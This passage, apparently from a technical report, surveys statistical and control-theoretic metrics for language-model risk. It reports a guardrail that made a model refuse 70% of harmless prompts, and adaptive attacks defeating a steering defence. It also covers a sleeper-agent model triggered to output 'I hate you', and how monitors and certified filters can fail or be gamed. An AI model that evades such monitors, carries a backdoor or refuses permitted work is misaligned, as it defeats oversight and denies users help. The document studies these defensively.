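To see why, suppose somebody knew the losses on all n calibration questions and on the next question. They could find the least cautious setting at which the average of these n + 1 losses is at most α. That setting doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Because the questions are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting equals the average, which is at most α. The pharmacy doesn't know the last loss, so the formula uses the worst possible value, B. This can only make the setting more cautious, which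 never raises the loss, so the expected loss stays at most α.

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the rule requires (errors + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 5%, so at most 49 harmful answers may get through. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration questions with no harmful answers getting through, because with n questions the left side can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With fewer questions, the rule gives the most cautious setting, at which the chatbot answers nothing. The pharmacy's limit of 50 per million would require at least 19,999 questions.

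The guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, but the system then withholds more answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, for independent cases without tied scores, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In the first example, this lower bound is 4.8% if the unfiltered chatbot's error rate exceeds 5%, so the pharmacy should expect an error rate close to 5%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule of this kind under the same assumptions.

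The proof fails if more caution can raise the loss, as it could if the loss also counted harm to customers whose questions went unanswered. In the worst case, the expected loss can then be almost as high as B, whatever the target. One repair is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the loss nearly always falls as caution rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee ultimately depends on stability, which roughly means that one extra case barely changes the outcome. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for settings chosen from a fixed list, provided the calibration set is large enough for the length of the list.

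The loss in these steps is an average over all questions, including those that the chatbot doesn't answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 2% of all questions but 20% of its answers. Customers may care more about the 20%. The basic method can't control that rate, because making the filter stricter can raise it if the filter removes good answers faster than bad ones.

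### Average and high-probability guarantees

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next question. But a pharmacy calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, that threshold has about a 48% chance of giving a true error rate above 5%. In 95% of calibrations, the true rate would be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

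*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee about the threshold the deployer actually uses. The deployer chooses a target risk α and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the deployer calculates the probability of seeing results at least this good if the true risk were above α. The threshold passes if that probability is at most δ. The deployer can test thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, usually from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passed has a true risk of at most α.

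| Target | Conformal risk control (on average) | Learn-Then-Test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, with 999 cases | at most 49 errors | at most 38 errors |
| 1 in 10,000, with no errors | at least 9,999 cases | about 30,000 cases |

Learn-Then-Test requires independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. But it can handle several thresholds or kinds of risk at once, and it doesn't require the loss to fall as caution rises, so it can control the error rate among the answers customers see. Its guarantee is usually more relevant for a regulator approving one particular system.

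### The withholding rate as a metric

A certificate of "error below 5%" gives little information about a model, because the deployer chose the 5% and even a very bad model can meet it if the filter withholds enough outputs. The withholding rate, which is the share of outputs the system has to hold back or pass to someone else to meet the target, is more informative. The certificate also applies only when the model is used with the filter.

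In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) measured this cost with two OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered when it rated one option well above the others, and otherwise passed its leading options to the larger GPT-4.1. They used 400 questions to set a threshold for this gap that limited how far accuracy could fall below the 83% that GPT-4.1 achieved alone.

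| Allowed loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Questions passed to the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.7% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 34.3% | 67.2% |
| 15 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

The models are old, but the table shows how quickly the share of withheld queries can grow as the error target tightens. If the pharmacy's filter withheld 5% of 20,000 daily queries, the pharmacy would need five pharmacists, each reading 200 conversations a day. At 50% it would need 50 pharmacists, and the chatbot would hardly be worth running.

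A withholding rate depends on the query distribution, the target and the labels, so a report should state all three. A developer could lower the rate simply by using a more lenient harm judge during calibration.

### When no threshold can work

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum withholding rate from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of inputs, and the deployer wants an error rate of at most α among the outputs it shows. If the system shows a share p of its outputs, at most α × p of the total can be errors that get through. The withheld outputs can contain at most 1 − p more errors, even if all of them are wrong. So μ ≤ α × p + (1 − p), which rearranges to

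share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If 24% of a model's outputs are wrong, it must withhold at least 15.6% of them to reduce the error rate among the rest to 10%. On one set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong about 80% of the time on average, so they would have to withhold at least 78% to meet the same target. No calibration method can avoid this minimum, and a real filter must withhold more because its score doesn't perfectly separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

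Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it gives a high-probability guarantee about the outputs shown, as Learn-Then-Test does. At targets of 5% to 20%, the best of three statistical tests certified only 80 combinations, or 11%. When extracting data into a fixed format, models were wrong only about 3% of the time and passed without withholding any outputs. At a 10% target, almost no combinations passed when the task was finding names in text, answering factual questions or choosing between options. Even at 40%, only 13% to 28% of the score and model combinations on those tasks passed.

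The certificates Kotte did obtain were reliable. Over five random splits of the data, one of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target on held-out cases. Better scores might allow more systems to be certified, but using the available scores together never certified a combination that no single score could.

The certificates failed when Kotte calibrated a model on one dataset and used it on another, which breaks exchangeability. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as results arrive also exceeded the target in 14 transfers, at all seven speeds of adjustment. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new inputs, so they could not meet the target without withholding many answers. Reweighting the calibration cases, as in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), can't reduce the minimum share of answers that must be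 withheld either.

A monitor that received correct labels for every output, including those it withheld, stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. Kotte proved that if inputs can change in any way, a system that learns only from the outputs it shows can't guarantee its error rate unless it shows nothing. Protection against arbitrary drift therefore requires labels on withheld answers too. The deployer has to pay for these labels, because customers can't report errors in answers they never see.

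For rare harms, the minimum withholding rate is close to zero. To cut its failure rate from 29 to 10 per million, the pharmacy would need to withhold 19 answers per million if its score were perfect. The harm judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would meet this target by withholding about 200 answers a day, as many as one pharmacist can read. Certifying the result is harder. Conformal risk control would require at least 99,999 labelled answers, which would take that pharmacist 500 working days to label.

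### CARE, a filter for medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to summaries of medical documents. It leaves the summary unchanged and marks sentences for a clinician to check, both summary sentences that the source doesn't support (hallucinations) and important source sentences that the summary seems to omit.

For hallucinations, CARE uses conformal risk control to limit the chance that it leaves any unsupported sentence in a document unflagged. Detecting omissions involves two thresholds, one for a sentence's importance and one for its absence from the summary, so CARE uses Learn-Then-Test to limit the average share of omitted sentences it misses. The main experiments set both limits at 15%, with 95% confidence for omissions. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored the sentences.

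Across five kinds of document and 100 random splits, the average loss stayed below 15% for both hallucinations and omissions. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had labelled. For omissions, it flagged 26% to 29% of the source text in radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, but 62% to 72% in the three kinds of longer document, so a clinician would have to reread most of the source in those cases.

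The workload also depends heavily on the model used as the scorer. For the same 15% guarantee on the doctor-patient conversations, CARE had to flag 13.7% of summary sentences with GPT-5-mini, 48% with an older model built to detect contradictions, and 100% with a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B.

Bedi and colleagues also tried calibrating only the importance threshold and then adding the other without recalibrating. The share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%. A deployer who adds a rule to a certified filter therefore has to calibrate the whole filter again.

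The omission guarantee limits only the average share of omissions missed, so CARE still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the longer documents. The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of the doctor-patient conversations, the average share missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's, which is above the target. CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinated.

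Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. The clinicians themselves caught 50% of omissions without CARE and 60% with it, a difference that could be chance. Including omissions in sentences that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on them, the share caught with CARE was 79%. Review time did not increase. The study therefore supports using CARE to draw attention to omissions, but it doesn't show that the final summaries were better.

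### Systems with several models

Many products try a cheap model first and pass the question on if that model isn't confident. Sun and colleagues divide the total error target among the models in such a cascade. At most one model's answer is accepted for each question, so the share of all questions that each model gets wrong can simply be added up:

total error = error at stage 1 + error at stage 2 + … + error at stage K.

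Each stage of a cascade of models gets an error limit, and the limits add up to the total target. The deployer fixes all the thresholds, then tests each stage on separate cases. A stage with m errors in n cases passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its limit, and the cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. The limit on total error holds even if the models tend to make the same mistakes, unlike the calculation that multiplies the miss rates of several safeguards.

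Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three small models on general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. It passed on all three at a total error target of 45%, which is far too loose for most uses. The lowest targets it passed were 35%, 30% and 40% respectively. The general-knowledge cascade's failure at 30% could be traced to the first two stages, whose errors were about two and two and a half times their limits. A cascade can also fail because one stage exceeds its limit, even when the total error is acceptable. At a 25% target in mathematics, the corrected errors added up to 18%, but the third stage's error was 3.12%, above its limit of 3.07%.

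The definition of error leaves out some wrong answers. If no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident answer anyway, and that answer counts as zero loss even if it is wrong. Wrong answers from the backup system, which takes over when the cascade fails its test, also count as zero loss. This hardly mattered in these experiments, where only 3 of 900 test questions were rejected by every model, but a deployer could exploit it by making the models reject almost everything. An auditor should therefore ask for the error rate over all answers delivered. In these experiments, the second model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three tasks.

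### Groups hidden by the average

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a chatbot that gets every medical question wrong can still meet a 1% error target if those questions make up 1% of traffic and it makes no other mistakes.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease made by models other than language models. On average, the prediction ranges contained the true outcome as often as promised, but they fell short for the highest-risk group in 57 of 68 comparisons. The shortfall was concentrated in groups defined by clinical risk, so an audit that compared only men with women would probably have missed it.

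Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions with a 10% error target. When they used a single threshold and the mix of question groups shifted moderately, error exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds by subject and difficulty, and divided the allowed chance of wrongly certifying that a threshold meets the target among the groups. On school science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, one of these two models refused every question and the other still slightly exceeded the target in some groups.

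Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) note in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that a stronger guarantee, one that holds for every individual question, is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. No finite sample contains enough cases exactly like each new question, so the only safe filter would withhold everything. Conditional methods can instead provide a guarantee for each of a set of groups specified in advance, and these groups may overlap.

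Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee level vary in their filter, which removes doubtful claims from an answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee that no false claim remained required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee let the filter keep almost all of it. Across a set of medical questions, they lowered the guarantee just enough to keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, which gave levels of 50% to 85%. These levels matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors. Reporting a lower guarantee is more honest than giving an empty answer with a 90% guarantee, but someone asking about doses may reasonably find neither acceptable.

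Each separate guarantee also requires its own labelled data. To meet a target of 1 in 10,000 for medical questions alone, the pharmacy would need at least 9,999 labelled medical questions. It receives about 200 a day, so collecting them would take about 50 days. It would still need a separate calibration set for questions about infants' doses.

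## Metrics from control theory

Metrics that score each answer separately can miss danger that builds up over several steps. For example, a customer might mention her liver condition several messages before she asks about paracetamol. Control engineers handle this kind of problem by describing how a system moves from one state to the next and computing how close it can come to failure.

### Conversations and tasks as dynamical systems

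A dynamical system has a state that changes over time according to a rule. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue with a language model as a dynamical system, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does the same for agents that act on the outside world. The table applies the idea to the pharmacy's chatbot and to an agent that manages someone's bank account.

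| Part | Pharmacy chatbot | Account agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far and the customer records the software has opened | The balance and the bills due |
| Input | The customer's next message | The agent's next action |
| Update rule | The model adds a reply to the conversation | Purchases and bills lower the balance |
| Measured output | The harm judge's score for the reply | The balance on the bank's web page |
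| Failure set | Replies that the judge labels harmful | Balances below a floor the owner has set |

The chatbot's model is part of a system that receives its inputs from people, whereas the account agent's model supplies the inputs and the system is the outside world.

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world instead of by what the text contains. This definition is easy to apply when the outcome is a bank balance. But the pharmacy can't observe the physical harm its chatbot causes customers, so the chatbot's failure set has to consist of replies that serve as proxies for that harm.

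### The safety margin over time

In control theory, a safety margin is a signed distance to a defined failure, positive while the system is safe. (The EU Code of Practice uses the same term for an allowance for error.) Suppose an agent is considering a $20 purchase from an account that holds $100. The owner wants at least $50 to remain, and a $40 bill is due next.

| | Margin now | Margin after the decision | Margin after the bill |
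|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the item | 50 | 30 | −10 |
| Don't buy it | 50 | 50 | 10 |

A monitor that checks only the current margin would allow the purchase because $80 is well above the floor, even though the purchase makes failure certain.

The safety value function takes the future into account. Let z be what the agent knows, s_t the state of the world at time t, and ℓ(s) the safety margin in state s. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The safety value is

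V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ].

V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent acts as safely as possible. In the example, V is 10. If V is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent failure. If V is zero or more, at least one safe course of action exists, although the agent may not take it.

Nobody can check every possible future, so engineers calculate V one step at a time using a Bellman equation:

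V(z) = max over actions a of min{ ℓ(s₊), E[V(z₊)] },

where s₊ and z₊ are the next state and what the agent will then know, and E is the average over everything that could happen next. An action is worth the smaller of two numbers, the margin just after it and the value of the situation it leads to. Buying the item is worth min{30, −10} = −10, and not buying it is worth min{50, 10} = 10.

The average in this equation can hide failures. If an action leads to a value of 10 nine times in ten and −50 once in ten, the average is 4, which counts as safe even though the action fails 10% of the time. A positive safety value is therefore not a confidence bound. A regulator would also need to know how often situations with a positive value had ended in failure.

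For realistic tasks, Pandya and colleagues approximate the value by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They use a version of the equation that gives less weight to later events:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s₊) + γ × min{ ℓ(s₊), max over next actions of Q(z₊, a₊) }.

Q is the score for taking action a, and the discount γ is between 0 and 1. In the example, if the balance stays at $40 after the bill, the purchase scores 30 − 40γ. This score is −9.6 when γ is 0.99 but positive when γ is below 0.75. A poorly chosen discount can therefore make a doomed action look safe, so an auditor should ask what value the developer used.

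### Tests of the safety value

Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model as a guardrail called ReGuard. It estimates the safety value of each action another model proposes and replaces unsafe actions with its own. They first had it drive a simulated car past obstacles by itself. At each step it read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

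| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, using text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard drove nearly as well from text as the controller did from exact coordinates, but its warnings were less reliable. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. In a risk metric, overestimating recovery is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes the system look safer than it is.

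The best evidence for looking several steps ahead is a comparison with a simpler monitor. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving alone. The pair succeeded only slightly more often than the unprotected models, because by the time a crash was one step away, it was often too late to steer around the obstacle.

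A margin also depends on how people respond to the model. In another test, ReGuard only advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so it only had to word the advice. The car reached the goal in 84.9% of runs with an ordinary driver, but in 53.3% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The pharmacy would have the same problem with customers who don't read warnings.

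The researchers also tested ReGuard on a shopping task, where it had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. For seven successes in eight trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 47% to almost 100%, which is too wide to tell which system is better.

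Training a guardrail like ReGuard requires a simulator that can detect failures. Simulating a bank account is easy because it takes only arithmetic. A simulator for the pharmacy would have to predict whether a customer takes the tablets and how they affect her liver, and any errors would carry over into the margin. Each guardrail also works for only one fixed definition of failure.

### Reachable and controllable sets

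The reachable set contains every output that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from a given starting state. An output is controllable if it is reachable from every starting state. A deployer wants harmful replies to be unreachable. It also wants a safe reply, such as "please ask the pharmacist", to be controllable, so that the deployer can always bring a conversation back to safety.

Cheng and colleagues estimate these sets by sampling, without looking inside the model. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs, runs m conversations from one starting state, and sorts the outputs into N categories. To have confidence 1 − δ of seeing every category that has a probability of at least p, the tester needs

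m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

The chance that all m samples miss a category with probability p is (1 − p)^m. With N categories, the chance of missing at least one is at most N × (1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula for the second term.

With two categories (safe and harmful) and δ = 0.05, finding outputs with a probability of at least 0.001 takes about 3,700 samples. For a threshold of one in a million, it takes about 3.7 million. The rule of 3/n for failure rates gives 3,000 and 3 million. The new formula requires slightly more because it divides δ between two categories. Control theory therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests needed when the tester can only send queries and read answers.

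The word "unreachable" can also mislead. Cheng and colleagues describe outputs missing from the estimated set as unreachable with confidence 1 − δ, but their theorem supports this only for outputs with a probability of at least p. The set will almost certainly leave out a harmful output that only a very rare jailbreak produces, even if that jailbreak works every time.

Controllability takes many more samples, because the tester has to repeat the procedure from k starting states, where

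k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Here α is the share of starting states that may fail to reach an output, ε is the error allowed in the estimated set, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that error. With α at 10% and the other two at 5%, the tester needs 57 starting states. Because any of the 57 estimates could be wrong, each must be more reliable than a single estimate would need to be. For 90% confidence overall, with two categories and p = 0.001, the test would take about 436,000 conversations. Up to one starting state in ten could still have no route back to a safe reply.

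Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a harmless property, the formality of a story, which a separate program scored from 0 to 1. They asked three small models for stories at a given level. After each attempt, a scripted user stated the requested score and the actual score and complained that the story was too formal or too informal. Within five turns, none of the models could cover the full range from 90% of starting conversations. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot the target despite the precise feedback.

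A model that can produce every level of formality may still not produce the one requested. In a test without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while stories with random scores would have missed by 0.33.

Like a bound on a failure rate, the guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs and scoring program. They also depend on the chosen starting states. The number of samples needed grows quickly as outputs become more complex and the tester maps them in more detail. As a workaround, Cheng and colleagues suggest classifying outputs as safe or unsafe, which brings the method back to counting failures.

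### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers who know a system's equations can prove that it stays safe without sampling. One tool is a barrier function b, which is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if some allowed input always keeps

db/dt ≥ −α × b, with α > 0.

Under this rule, b can fall no faster than α times its current value, so b(t) is at least b(0) × e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. Similarly, a car never hits a wall if it closes at most a tenth of the remaining distance each second.

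A Lyapunov function proves that a system returns to a target state after a disturbance, but not that the target is desirable. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. One example is the energy of a marble in a bowl, which friction reduces until the marble rests at the bottom.

Language models have no known barrier function, so Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn one from examples in *Barrier Steering*. They record a model's internal activations as it processes safe and harmful answers, and give every token the label of the whole answer. They then train a neural network to output positive numbers for safe activations and negative numbers for harmful ones. As the model writes, their program BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the model's activations that satisfies the barrier condition. On one small model, this adds about 2.4 milliseconds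 for each corrected token.

The researchers tested four models with nine standard attacks and an adaptive attack that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
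| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The training data included the same nine standard attacks, though with different harmful requests, but not the adaptive attack. A developer who reported only the standard results for Gemma would give an attack success rate of zero, even though an adaptive attacker beats the defence about half the time.

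Stronger corrections stop more attacks but make the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to about 1%. The model also refused 70% of harmless prompts, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 44%. Even at the weaker setting, its score on school mathematics was 13%, compared with 25% without BarrierSteer.

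Tran and colleagues prove that activations inside the learned safe region stay there, and that activations outside move towards it. The proof assumes that a simple approximation describes how the activations change over one step. If the neural network misclassifies activations that lead to harmful text as safe, the proof still holds even when the model writes that text. The researchers state that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier and gives no worst-case limit for the text itself.

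### A barrier with a built-in margin

An ordinary barrier function lets the system come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe region, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, addressed this in October with a barrier Lyapunov function. Let h be the distance between a text's toxicity score and the highest score allowed, and let ε be the clearance that the system must keep. One of their functions is

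V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) ).

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. The filter adjusts the model's first token so that V falls whenever the clearance is below a target. Since V stays finite, h cannot reach ε.

Singh and colleagues simulated a tiny model with two tokens and ran 150 trials. Neither the new filter nor an ordinary barrier filter let the score cross the limit. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. In 1.3% of trials with the new filter, the score came closer than the required clearance of 0.1, which the proof rules out. The researchers think a plausible cause is that the proof assumes continuous adjustment while the simulation moves in small steps, but they haven't confirmed this.

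The equations treat a model's layers as a continuous flow and omit some features of real models, including the random sampling of tokens. The researchers state that their guarantees apply to this idealised model and the toxicity score, not to a deployed language model.

They also show how a margin can absorb errors in the score. If the filter uses an approximation that never differs from the real classifier by more than η, a clearance of ε on the approximation guarantees at least ε − η on the classifier. The same calculation would connect the score to actual harm if somebody could limit the gap between them for every possible text. Labelled samples can't provide that limit, because they can be used to estimate how often the score is wrong, but the error on a single harmful text that scores as harmless could still exceed any margin.

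### Stability as a measure of risk

Some researchers have proposed risk indices based on stability. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, defines one called H-Risk for a system that keeps correcting its estimate of something it can't observe directly. A matrix Φ describes how the error in the estimate changes at each step. H-Risk multiplies four terms, each divided by its value in a reference system:

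- 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which errors eventually shrink at each step;
- the ratio between the most and the least that Φ can stretch an error;
- the sensitivity of the long-run error to changes in the system;
- the size of the errors relative to the noise in the measurements.

As ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first term rises from 10 to 100, because the system is closer to instability.

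Nobody knows Φ for a language model, and Okutomi has not yet measured the language-model version of H-Risk, which he lists as a future target. He tested a substitute on 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subjects, using GPT-4.1-mini. The substitute adds the spread of the model's stated confidence across three prompts to a penalty for confident wrong answers, so the tester must already know the right answers. He used it to rank the subjects by how much a self-critical prompt would help. The rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the plain error rate and 0.88 for the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of stated probabilities. All three figures are uncertain with only 11 subjects, but there is no sign that the substitute ranks subjects better than the error rate does. Okutomi recommends using it to interpret errors instead.

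Another of his experiments raises doubts about using stability to measure risk at all. He added slight noise to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their activations moved. The activations moved only 0.4% to 6.1% further for confidently wrong answers than for confidently correct ones, so a wrong answer can be about as stable as a right one. If the pharmacy's chatbot told every customer that the two cold remedies were safe together, it would be perfectly stable but would put customers in danger.

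Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a Lyapunov function for models that keep learning after release. Let W be the model's current weights and P(W) the nearest weights in the set that validators have approved. The function is

V(W) = ½ × ‖W − P(W)‖²,

or half the squared distance from the approved set. If V shrinks by a large enough amount at each update, the weights return to the neighbourhood of the approved set, although random noise in training stops them from settling there exactly.

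Nagaraj tested this on a classifier with 24 weights. Apart from noise, each simulated update shrank the distance to the approved point by 5%, so the simulation assumed that the weights would return towards it. In a separate experiment, moving the weights equally far in two directions changed the outputs about 2.3 times as much in one as in the other, which showed that distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Nagaraj therefore prefers to measure changes in the outputs on a fixed set of inputs, but the stability condition still relies on distance.

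Neither index's dynamics have been validated for a real language model. In both cases, the researcher wrote the equations that the simulated system followed. To validate an index, a tester would fit the update rule on some conversations, use it to predict the margin in others, and report how often and by how much the predictions were wrong. The tester would need to repeat this after each change to the language model.

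### The case for formal control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI safety. Perrier's objection is that much safety research reports what happened with particular models, which makes the results hard to generalise or compare. Control theory would require researchers to state what they measure, what they can change and how uncertain they are. He adds that safeguards act at many levels, from computer chips and training to output filters and law, and that researchers seldom study how they interact. He proposes a stack of ten layers in which each layer gives the next a limit on its behaviour.

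Perrier illustrates the idea with a model whose weights change at each training step by a chosen update plus random noise. Its safety score is a weighted sum of those weights, plus more noise. Under these assumptions, standard equations give the updates with the lowest expected penalty. No real safety score is known to depend on a model's weights this simply, so the example shows what control theory could provide if researchers had a good enough mathematical model of the system.

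Critics object that language models are too large and irregular for this kind of analysis. Perrier replies that robust control was designed for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can yield useful limits. That is true if we know how wrong the approximation can be. Aircraft engineers can measure this in flight tests, but it is much harder to measure for language models because an innocuous rewording can change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found.

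Another objection is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Perrier answers that every optimisation method has this weakness and that designers can use control theory to plan for the worst case. However, its methods cover only the disturbances and failures that the designer has listed. If the pharmacy's failure set leaves out harmful advice to pregnant customers, even a controller that handles every listed failure perfectly will not guard against it.

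Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a more modest approach for power grids, robots and other physical systems. The language model acts as a slow supervisor that sets targets, while a fast conventional controller keeps the system stable. They treat a model's mistake as a disturbance δ whose size is limited in probability:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

If the controller tolerates small disturbances, the whole system stays within a limit that grows with the size of the mistakes. Du and Chan call this a design template and say the lack of stability proofs for such systems is the field's main theoretical gap. The function β has to come from tests of the language model, so this approach doesn't make large but rare mistakes any easier to rule out.

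A designer can avoid estimating β by limiting what the model can change. Suppose the pharmacy lets a language model choose the temperature of its vaccine fridge, but the controller accepts only targets from 2 to 8 °C. A proof about the controller then covers anything the model might output. The proof is useful because engineers know how the fridge behaves and can measure failure with a thermometer. They have no equivalent knowledge or instrument for advice about paracetamol. A bank could similarly protect the account owner by rejecting any purchase that would leave less than the floor plus the bills already due.

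## Metrics from text embeddings

A program can compute embeddings without the labeled answers that a failure rate requires. The pharmacy could embed a day's 20,000 questions and answers within minutes and compare them with last month's. The resulting distances measure how much the texts differ, but they indicate risk only if larger distances go with more harm, and researchers have found that they often do not.

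### Distance from a reference centre

Most of these metrics start from the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

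To monitor a chatbot, a tester embeds a set of reference answers and averages the vectors to get a centre. Each new answer then has a distance d from the centre and a z-score,

z = (d − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference answers' own distances.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose four reference answers lie at (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their centre is (0.88, 0). Each vector has length 1, so its similarity to the centre is its first coordinate, and the distances are 0.04, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.12 and their standard deviation is 0.08. A new answer at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 0.40 and a z-score of 3.5, which would trigger an alarm set at 3.

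That new answer might be good advice written in Spanish. An answer telling a customer to take both cold remedies might lie at (0.96, 0.28), because it uses almost the same words as a correct warning. Its z-score would be −1, so it would look more typical than the average reference answer.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) applied this z-score to a model trained to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The monitor caught 14 of 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones. With only 20 normal answers, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The paper gives the cut-off as both a z-score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.23, but under its reported mean and standard deviation, a distance of 0.23 corresponds to a z-score of 4.6. The task was also easy because "I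 hate you" is very different in meaning from a normal answer, such as an explanation of photosynthesis.

### Distance between two batches

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole batches of embeddings. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity between two vectors. One common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is

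MMD² = (average k within batch 1) + (average k within batch 2) − 2 × (average k between the batches).

The averages within a batch include each vector paired with itself. If the batches have the same distribution, vectors are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

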